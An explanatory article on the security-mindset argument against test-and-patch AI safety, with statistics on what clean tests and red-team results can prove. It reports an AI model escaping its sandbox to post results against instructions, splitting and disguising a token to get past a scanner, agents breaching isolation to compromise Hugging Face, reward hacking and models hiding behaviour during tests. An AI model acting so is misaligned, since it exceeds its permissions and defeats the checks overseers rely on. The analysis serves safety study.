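# The security mindset argument against test-and-patch approaches to AI safety

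## The argument and the practice it opposes

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers work largely by testing a system, fixing each failure they find and testing again (test-and-patch). Proponents of the security mindset argument hold that this practice cannot make a system safe when something is searching for its failures, because the search leads to the cases the tests missed. The idea comes from computer security, where specialists called the same practice "penetrate and patch". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known form for AI in 2017.

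Both sides agree that test-and-patch works in reliability engineering, which measures and lowers how often a system fails on ordinary inputs. If one request in a thousand crashes a program, testers will soon find the crash, and each such fix lowers the failure rate. They disagree about whether the method still works when an adversary (a person or system trying to make another system fail) or some other strong pressure pushes the system towards untested cases.

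### Test-and-patch as AI developers practise it

A developer first tests a new language model with evaluations, which are sets of tasks with scored answers. People or programs called red-teamers also try to make the model fail, for example by finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The developer retrains the model on what they find, or puts filters around it, and then releases it in stages. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to sufficiently minimize the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stages that run from research in sealed environments, through closely monitored use by staff, to public release, and includes a procedure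 for incidents after release.

The argument for testing and patching is that failures are hard to foresee. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes safety as a science in which developers learn from releases as well as from theory. Earlier, after two years of giving outside developers access to its language models, OpenAI had reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

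OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the best recent statement of the rationale, along with an account of failures in a staff trial of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff set the model a public benchmark and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from outside systems, and made the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an authentication token, a secret string that grants access. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them only when the program ran.

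OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged the misbehaviour that was still missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

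This is the most careful form of test-and-patch. The company wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so it limits and monitors early use so that failures its tests miss do little harm. It also conceded that missed failures may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks.

In a 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, defended repair after the fact on more general grounds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a hypothetical robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person first, its best plan for fetching coffee includes disabling the person. LeCun answered that only incompetent designers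 would leave out "a mechanism by which new terms in the objective could be added" to prevent bad behaviour they had not foreseen. (The objective is the quantity that a system works to maximize.) He pointed to Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost wings. Russell thought the Facebook example supported his own side, since the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun has since put more weight on design. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he favours systems with built-in guardrails, which would be safe by construction.

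In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), Ben Pace identified an assumption behind LeCun's 2019 answer. Anyone who patches a flaw and then relaxes assumes that no stronger optimizer will look for similar flaws. Fixing flaws as they appear is often good enough when people trigger them by accident. But by the time the owner of an insecure government computer notices an intruder, the intruder is already inside and acting.

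### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Security Mindset* (2008), contrasted engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. One of his examples came from a student on a security course at the University of Washington, who had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving the attendant only her surname. Someone with a security mindset would ask whether anyone who knew a customer's surname could take the car, while most customers would just be glad of the convenience. Testing the procedure on a thousand honest customers would not have revealed the flaw, because each of them would have collected the right car.

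Some of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers study failure too. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals consider failures caused by an intelligent opponent. Cahalan added that unintelligent failures are often orders of magnitude more likely. Critics of the security mindset argument tend to think the same about AI. Schneier does not reject patching. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, he points out that a defender who finds an exploitable hole can patch it and permanently deny it to attackers.

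Yudkowsky divided the skill in two and said the division was his own. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, he called the easier half "ordinary paranoia". It consists of imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder half consists of asking which assumptions a system's safety rests on and removing those that might fail under pressure. Below, "security mindset" means this harder half.

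His main example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the password file, so he hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. Safety then depends on nobody being able to read that part, and the protective code may itself contain the bug that lets an attacker in. Encrypting the file relies on a similar assumption, though it looks safer. The computer must be able to decrypt the file to check a password, so it has to keep the key somewhere, and safety depends on nobody being able to get both the file and the key, or trick the machine into decrypting the file for them. Hiding more keys in more places helps less than it seems to, because the obstacles are not independent. An attacker who got the first two keys by reading the disk directly can probably get the seventh the same way.

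A one-way hash removes the need for the assumption. A hash function turns a password into a string that is easy to compute but, if the function is sound, infeasible to reverse. The computer stores only this string. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the two strings. An attacker who reads the whole file cannot log in with the strings in it, and cannot get the machine to decrypt a password because the machine never stored one.

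Other assumptions could still fail: the hash might be breakable, a user might choose "password", or an attacker might read the password from memory just after the user types it. Yudkowsky's professional therefore still protects the file as a second line of defence, and adds a salt (random characters that the computer mixes into each password before hashing) in case a user chooses a weak password. Yudkowsky accepted extra layers but objected to people stacking them up without a primary defence that they have good reason to trust.

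He said a system's security rests on a story about why the system is safe, and suggested writing that story in neutral, factual terms. Instead of "Nobody can guess the password", the designer should write, for example, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. Fifty bits correspond to about 10^15 equally likely passwords, so an attacker who spent all trillion tries on one account would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The designer can then ask whether each number is believable.

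Safety-critical industries use a more formal version of this story called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI, one of the main practitioners of test-and-patch, thus now accepts that a developer needs an argument as well as test results, though it doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

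### The argument in five steps

The argument also depends on optimization pressure, meaning strong selection for an outcome by any process, whether or not anyone intends harm. Attackers, training algorithms and capable agents all exert it.

1. Tests cover a tiny part of the inputs and situations that a complex system can meet.
2. Ordinary use rarely reaches the failures that remain in the untested part.
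3. Optimization pressure does reach them.
4. Capable AI systems are under such pressure or exert it themselves.
5. So a clean test record does not show that a capable AI system is safe.

Premise 1 holds for any system that accepts long inputs, because there are far more possible inputs than anyone can test. But this proves little on its own. Engineers test a bridge under a handful of loads and trust the result for the loads in between, because the physics of steel justifies this. Small coverage is a problem only where behaviour on the tested cases is a poor guide to behaviour on similar untested ones, and researchers have to determine by experiment where that is true.

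Premise 2 is about how often ordinary use exposes failures. Probability theory gives the chance that ordinary traffic will miss a rare failure, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a machine that takes in one kilobyte at a time. Usage records show how often people actually encounter failures. OpenAI's staff were using its long-running model for work, not trying to attack anything, and still found failures that the evaluations had missed. A defender of test-and-patch can fairly count that as a success for monitored use. A proponent of the security mindset argument can answer that the sandbox flaw surfaced only because the model spent an hour looking for it.

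Researchers can assess premise 3 by comparing a fixed list of known attacks with adaptive attacks, which someone designs or adjusts to defeat a particular defence. They measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system misbehave. If the rate rises steeply once attackers adapt, the attackers are finding failures that the fixed list missed. The history of attacks on conventional software is also evidence on this premise.

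Premise 4 claims that AI systems face pressure from outsiders and also exert pressure themselves. The outside pressure is well documented. People write jailbreaks and plant prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. The claim that AI systems exert pressure themselves is more contested, and some critics deny that a training process resembles an attacker at all. The relevant evidence comes from incidents with working agents and from experiments on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective by means its designers did not want. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to use them without step-by-step human direction. A model can therefore carry out a very strong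 search, but this does not establish that models do so when nobody has asked them to.

The premises support the narrow conclusion that, on this account, it is a mistake to infer that a determined search would find no more faults just because testers found no more. A clean record is still good evidence about inputs like those in the tests. The argument also does not show that the system is unsafe or that red-teaming is a waste of time, since red-teamers find real faults.

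### Optimization without malice

In Yudkowsky's MIRI dialogue, the philanthropist suggests that the difficulty lies in facing a clever opponent, and the professional replies that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Anything that selects systematically for an outcome can drive a system into states that its designers never imagined. A system with no way of misbehaving would be safe from an opponent of any intelligence. In *AI safety mindset* (2017), Yudkowsky compared security engineers, who face attackers looking for any flaw, with AI safety researchers, who face systems that may find unforeseen ways to optimize whatever they are optimizing.

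The split authentication token is a small example of the pattern. The model was trying to solve the problem its users had set, and when a scanner blocked one method, it switched to a similar one. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the unwanted behaviour closest to one just forbidden. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) describes a larger case. During cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, the company's agents broke through their isolation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

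LeCun's proposal is vulnerable if each new term in the objective covers only the behaviour that prompted it, because the optimizer can move on to another behaviour that no term covers. However, he expected future systems to have a trainable part in their objective, so that their handlers could teach them to behave properly without writing every rule by hand. A correction might then carry over to similar cases that nobody had listed. Much of the disagreement is about how far corrections would carry over, and whether they would still do so under strong optimization.

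Yudkowsky's suggestions for AI follow the model of the hash. If a developer does not know how fast a system might improve itself, the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait until a person has checked the result. This removes the assumption that an operator will react in time. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the proposal still depends on the suspension mechanism working.

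### The separate claim about second chances

Yudkowsky and others also believe that the first catastrophic failure of a sufficiently capable AI system would leave nobody able to try again. This claim about stakes is independent of the claim about search. A space probe gets one launch even though nobody is attacking it. Google, as Pace noted, spent years making its search rankings harder to game, and could continue because no single successful manipulation was fatal.

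In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the sequel to his earlier dialogue, Yudkowsky has his security professional grant that fixing bugs as they show up is probably the better use of limited resources when a software failure would destroy nothing important. The developers' case depends on the same condition. OpenAI once pictured human-level AI arriving at a single discontinuous moment, so it treated GPT-2 with great caution. It now expects a continuous series of systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. That plan works only if people can recover from every failure along the way.

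Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suspected that the two sides in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* were divided partly by the stakes. He suggested that LeCun and his co-author Tony Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept such a risk to human existence. The arithmetic supports Russell if the figure applies separately to each new system. If a hundred systems each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an irrecoverable failure, the chance that at least one fails in that way is nearly 10 per cent, even if nothing is searching for weaknesses.

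Test-and-patch requires failures that people can observe and survive. Optimization pressure makes that harder because it raises the odds that something will find the remaining failures, and if a failure is irreversible, nobody can repair it. If the system can also conceal the weaknesses it finds, earlier tests would reveal no problems, however many the developer ran. Pace compares this to a bridge that seeks out its own weak points, hides them until it can bring itself down all at once, and then destroys all the other bridges in the world.

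A commenter on Pace's post, who assumed that AI would advance gradually, accepted only part of this picture. The commenter argued that developers would not at first face a strong optimizer working against their detectors. The danger was that a random failure would turn into an adversarial one and become hard to correct. Developers would therefore need very low failure rates even without an adversary, which is a reliability engineering problem. The commenter also allowed that unprincipled fixes, one for each problem as it appears, might be enough, but disliked the argument because it was unclear what would count as such a fix.

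## What passing tests can prove, and how a search for failures changes the odds

If a system passes every test, the tester can estimate an upper limit on how often it fails. Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it ordinarily receives, and the tester picks n of those inputs at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of all n tests passing satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

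Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only death rates above 1 per cent. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above 1 per cent, at least 95 in 100 series of 300 operations would include a death.

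### One example worked through

If a developer runs 3 million tests on inputs from ordinary traffic and sees no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than about one in a million. Over a billion uses, the developer can then expect at most about 1,000 failures. But if an attacker's search method raises the chance of failure to 1 in 100 per try, the attacker needs 100 tries on average to cause a failure, and has a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one within 300.

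The tests constrain the one-in-a-million failure rate, and therefore the 1,000 failures, as long as the billion uses resemble the tests. They don't constrain the attacker's 1-in-100 success rate, which depends on how the attacker chooses inputs, unless something limits that choice. If no input could be more than M times as common in the attacker's tries as in ordinary traffic, the attacker's success rate could be at most M times the ordinary failure rate. Going from one in a million to 1 in 100 requires making failing inputs at least 10,000 times as common, and an attacker can easily exceed that by finding one failing input and submitting it repeatedly.

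The figure of 1,000 failures is an upper bound, and the true number could be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that conservative upper bounds can mislead when people use them to make further predictions. A planner who treats the bound as a forecast, for example, may spend money in the wrong place. The paper recommends working with the whole range of plausible rates and using any other knowledge of the system.

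Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a prediction of that kind in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, in a particular mathematical sense, and then watches a program run for t0 hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t0/(t0 + t). A program that has survived 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. If uses replace hours in the formula, the system with 3 million clean tests has about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting through a billion uses without a failure. A developer with good reasons to trust the design could justify a higher figure, but those reasons would have to come from outside the tests.

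### Why patching slows down even without an attacker

Some uses require failure rates far below one in a million. Civil aviation sets a limit of 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour for critical equipment. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that this is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure. The same reasoning applies to a widely used AI service that handles a billion requests a day, or about 10^13 in 30 years. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one catastrophe per 30 years, its developer would need about 3 × 10^13 tests without a failure, three times the number of requests the service would handle in that time.

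Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure, and one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

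This calculation assumes that the program doesn't change during testing. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, also asked whether finding and fixing bugs along the way would reduce the testing time needed. They used results from an earlier experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan tested and repaired six programs. One program, A1, still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair. The second repair reduced this to 11 per cent and the third to 0.26 per cent. The next three repairs together reduced it only to 0.077 per cent.

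Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates. The line implies that each repair cuts the rate to about a quarter of what it was. A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second gets 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so it may fail on no more than about 2.8 in 10^15 inputs. On this line, A1 would reach that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would appear only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per test. For the six programs, the predicted wait for the last bug ran from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

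These are extrapolations over many orders of magnitude from a handful of repairs, and Butler and Finelli assumed the trend would continue that far only to show that the method fails even then. More skilful repair would not help much, because testers have to see the last bug before they can fix it, and by then it is so rare that seeing it takes tens of thousands of years or more. Test-and-patch therefore cannot practically reach extreme reliability, even without an adversary.

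Faster testing helps in some cases. If a system needs only one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same ten-hour mission falls to 16 days. This doesn't work for flight control, which needs at least ten decisions a second. Butler and Finelli also considered a system that receives one input a minute and can be tested 1,000 times faster than real time. Finding the last bug that needs to be found would still take between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program.

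Another possible shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 10^12 runs. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could be almost as unreliable as a single version. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers cannot easily rule out shared failures in a highly reliable system, because failures that coincide once in 10 million hours would probably not show up in 100 years of testing. Yudkowsky's example of hidden encryption keys has the same weakness, and so might several filters around a language model if one unusual phrasing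 gets past them all.

Littlewood and Strigini reported diminishing returns from testing a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain cause failures more rarely. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

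They also questioned the usual assumption that each repair works. A repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault may be. Testing alone can give confidence in the repaired program only after another long run. This is a problem for AI developers, who often repair a language model by retraining it. Retraining can change answers to requests unrelated to the original failure, so earlier clean results may not hold for the new model.

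Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into it. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts became more important, such as whether the test equipment worked and whether the program that judged each answer was right. AI developers can also run millions of tests cheaply, and they often use another model to grade the answers. If that grader misses a certain kind of harmful answer, more tests will not reveal it.

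*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a way to reduce the number of tests. Sampling alone needs about three billion clean runs to certify a failure rate of 10^-9. But if symbolic reasoning proves the program correct on all but a small region of its inputs, testers only need to sample that region. If the region receives one input in a thousand, the failure rate inside it only has to be below one in a million, which takes about three million clean runs to certify. The saving comes entirely from the proof, which a developer would first have to obtain.

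### What a search adds

The one-kilobyte machine in Yudkowsky's MIRI dialogue has 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2408, because a kilobyte is 8,000 bits. Even if 10^100 of them make the machine misbehave, the probability that a random input is bad is only about 10^-2308. If the machine had received a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them was bad would be less than 10^-2280.

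Someone who understands the machine may still find a bad input. Suppose the machine misbehaves whenever the first 7,668 bits match a string written in its code. The other 332 bits can take any values, so there are about 10^100 bad inputs. Random testing will almost certainly never produce the string, but anyone who reads the code can copy it.

The example shows that the gap between accidental and deliberate failure can be arbitrarily large, but not how large it usually is. An attacker who could only submit random inputs would do no better than the tester. Attackers get their advantage from information, such as source code, error messages or experience with similar systems. Ordinary use is not random either. People send meaningful requests, which cluster in a tiny part of the input space and may trigger a fault more or less often than random bits would.

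In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that an attacker can win even without better information. In his example, a large product such as Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, each of which causes a failure about once in a billion hours of testing. The attacker has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of people with PhDs and help from allied governments, and can test for 10 million hours a year.

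With a million bugs present, some bug appears about every 1,000 hours, so the attacker finds one in the first year. The defender finds about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, and so has only about a 1 per cent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and a 10 per cent chance, but these do not follow from his starting figures, and the correct figures give the attacker a larger advantage.) The defender usually loses despite having 10,000 times the attacker's resources, because the attacker can use any bug, while the defender has to find the same one the attacker found.

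This result depends heavily on every bug being equally rare. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), called the million-bug example an extreme case and gave a more general model of how reliability grows with testing. Suppose bug i makes a random test fail with probability E_i. The probability that it remains undetected after t tests is about e^(−E_i t). If testers fix every bug they find, the expected failure rate after t tests is the sum of E_i e^(−E_i t) over all bugs.

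After t tests, testers have almost certainly removed the common bugs, and the extremely rare ones add very little to the total failure rate. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs that show up about once in t tests. If each order of magnitude of rarity contains about the same number of bugs, the total failure rate is k/t, where k is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. Anderson argued that large programs follow this pattern over a wide range of testing times. The mean time to failure is then t/k, so a system needs at least ten times as much testing to become ten times as reliable. The straight line that Butler and Finelli fitted to program A1 implies much the same relationship.

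The two versions of Anderson's model give very different results for a defender who has tested for 10 million hours. If all million bugs are equally rare, this testing lengthens the attacker's expected search only from 1,000 hours to about 1,010. If the bugs vary in rarity and k is, say, 1,000, the attacker's expected search takes 10,000 hours, or ten years at the attacker's pace. Test-and-patch can therefore hold off a weak attacker for a long time when a system's bugs vary widely in rarity, but it does very little when a huge number of equally rare bugs remain. Nobody can tell from a clean test record alone which case applies.

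Anderson's 2001 paper described several ways to overcome the attacker's advantage. Perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security, though the attacker could offset this by recruiting 100 volunteers. A single repair might remove a large class of bugs, as a new compiler might do for stack overflows, a common type of memory error. Designers might also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. For AI, the trainable objective that LeCun proposed would help in the same way as the new compiler if each correction also prevented related jailbreaks.

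### Why better bug-finding tools need not favour the defender

In the 2002 paper, Anderson proved that under ideal conditions, neither better testing tools nor secrecy helps defenders in the long run. Suppose a company hides its source code and this makes every bug λ times harder to find. An attacker then finds the remaining bugs λ times more slowly. But if the company's own testers worked under the same handicap, they did only 1/λ as much effective testing and left more bugs behind. The failure rate that the attacker sees is (1/λ) × k/(t/λ), which is k/t again. The λs also cancel when a new tool makes bugs easier to find.

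By this reasoning, a program that generates jailbreaks automatically gives neither side a lasting advantage if both have it. A developer can still gain by using it first, because the result describes a long-run balance between testers and attackers working under the same conditions.

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* lists the assumptions, which are strict: there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, testers discover them at random, and someone fixes each bug as soon as it is found. Real systems break these assumptions in ways that can favor either attackers or defenders. IBM, for example, fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and such a delay gives attackers time to exploit a known bug.

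Related bugs also change the odds, because finding one can lead attackers to others. Banks had used specialised processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years with little outside scrutiny. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the processors lost most of their protective value. On the other hand, one repair may fix a whole family of related bugs. Anderson also noted that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. A developer who counts only hours of testing may therefore overestimate what the company's own red team has achieved.

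### How far a clean red-team result should change one's mind

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a developer or regulator usually has to choose between competing hypotheses about a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a clean result should shift the odds between them. The main example compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of test prompts with the hypothesis that the fraction is p/2. The probability that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)^n under the first hypothesis and (1 − p/2)^n under the second. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the factor by which a clean result should raise the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis, which is about e^(np/2) when p is small.

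Kaur applied the formula to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. The formula also gives the number of clean prompts that would shift the odds tenfold.

| Harm rate under the worse hypothesis | Shift in odds from 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times | 46,049 |
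| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 times | 460,514 |

Someone who began with even odds between a harm rate of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 200 should end up about 93 per cent confident in the lower figure. If the choice were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the same clean result would barely change the odds. Kaur calls the largest shift that a result can produce within a given budget the "evidential ceiling". With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the lower of two harm rates, one half the other, if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, a developer needs other evidence, such as forecasts that extrapolate from more common misbehaviour.

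The algebra is sound, but one of Kaur's conclusions is easy to misread. Kaur finds that above a harm rate of about 1 in 750, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with a single failure. The two results favour opposite hypotheses only up to a rate of about 1 in 375, so a clean run outweighs an opposing failure only between those two rates. Above 1 in 375, a run with one failure also favours the safer hypothesis, a change of direction that Kaur notes. At 1 in 100, for example, the worse hypothesis predicts about five failures and the safer one two or three, so a run with one failure favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of about 6.8.

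If testers can reproduce a harmful answer, they have shown that the model is capable of giving it. A clean run on a list of prompts can hardly rule out this capability, because another prompt might still elicit the answer.

The formula covers human or automated red-teamers who adjust their attacks as they go, but Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because 100 messages that each depend on the last reply are not 100 independent tests. Even so, one campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a red team would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If it fails to break the model, the odds in favour of safety rise ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts for the same increase at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team would break safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure to break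 this one is no evidence of safety. A high attack success rate on other models is therefore not enough to make a clean result convincing.

To use this calculation, a developer must know how often the red team succeeds against a model that has the dangerous capability. Kaur suggests measuring this rate on a reference model known to have the capability, and says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, would weaken the evidence further. A model that hides its behaviour only during tests would be harder to catch than the reference model, so the measured rate would overstate the red team's ability.

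Most published prompt lists also contain less independent evidence than their length suggests, because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about 29 per cent as much information as the same number of independent prompts, so 520 prompts would count as about 150 independent ones. Kaur also points out that a test with no failures can't establish a limit on harm in real use without a further assumption that links the test prompts to real use.

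### Where lower ordinary error also makes attacks harder

Researchers have found such a link in image recognition. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person would barely notice, but that a classifier gets wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed that how close these errors lie to the original image is related to how often the classifier fails on copies of that image with random noise added.

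The relationship is exact for a linear classifier, which divides the space of images with a flat boundary. Suppose the classifier makes errors at a rate μ when random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of an image's numerical values. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then −σΦ^-1(μ), where Φ^-1 converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and a 1 per cent error rate, that distance is about 0.23. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures with 3,072 values each, typical noise of this strength moves an image by about 5.54. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change less than a twentieth as large.

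The formula also implies that if three million clean tests with this noise put a linear classifier's error rate below one in a million, its nearest error must be at least 0.475 away, about twice as far as before. Random tests do constrain an attacker here, because with a flat boundary the error rate under noise determines how far an attacker must move an input to cause an error. But this distance grows slowly as the error rate falls. An error rate of one in a billion would extend it only to about 0.6, still far below the 5.54 of typical noise.

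Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues tested several image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, most results were close to those predicted for a flat boundary. They also used a theorem showing that, for any classifier with a given error rate in noise, the typical distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is no greater than it would be with a flat boundary. A classifier that often fails in noise must therefore also be easy to attack from most noisy images. A classifier that rarely fails in noise may still be easy to attack, because it could have errors close by in unusual directions.

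Training experiments partly supported the practical side of the argument. Classifiers that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images became moderately harder to attack, though training directly on adversarial examples worked better. A classifier trained on adversarial examples was also more accurate on noisy images. But on the most severe changes in contrast its accuracy was about 55 per cent, against 85 per cent for an ordinary classifier, so a fix for one kind of disturbance can reduce accuracy under another. Several proposed defences that other researchers had already broken did not improve performance in random noise, so a simple noise test would have exposed them.

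In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied ordinary errors and adversarial examples on an artificial image problem where they knew the correct answer for every possible image. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary errors clustered near the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images hard. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, so an ordinary test set would be a misleading guide to where an attacker could succeed. However, training with random noise removed most of these obvious mistakes. The effect was similar to the 90 per cent reduction they saw when they restricted the attacker to realistic images.

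Both results support training and testing on a wide range of disturbances, even when no attacker supplies them. Randomized smoothing, a later defence, turns the link between noise and small changes into a guarantee. But the link holds only if the attacker stays close to an image the classifier already gets right. Someone writing a jailbreak can replace the entire prompt, and a model's low error rate around one prompt is little evidence of how it will respond to a completely different one.

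## Whether anything searches for flaws when nobody is attacking

The calculations above assumed attackers who chose inputs to make a system fail, but most people who use AI systems want them to work. Premise 4 of the security mindset argument is that capable systems still come under optimization pressure, or exert it themselves. That pressure could come from hostile users, the algorithm that trains a model, the trained model's own planning, or developers who keep whichever version scores best. How well test-and-patch works depends on whether the source of the pressure adapts when someone fixes a flaw. If it doesn't, every fix that works is a lasting gain.

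### How each source of pressure responds to a fix

When a jailbreak stops working, a hostile user can easily read the refusal, reword the prompt, try again and tell others what worked. Fixes still make jailbreaking harder, and alignment researcher Quintin Pope noted in 2023 that ChatGPT had become much more resistant after OpenAI trained it against the jailbreaks people were using.

Training can become a search for flaws even when nobody is attacking, depending on where the model's score comes from. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes the numbers inside a model (its weights) in many small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. Developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer, to provide that score. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that exploiting the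 reward model is then part of the training objective, since an answer it wrongly rates highly scores as well as a good one. If the developer corrects one of the reward model's mistakes and training continues, gradient descent can move the model towards another. The algorithm therefore adapts to the fix, although it has no representation of the developer and makes no plans. People can keep correcting the reward model during training, but the model being trained may exploit mistakes faster than people can correct them, or may learn to give answers that mislead people too.

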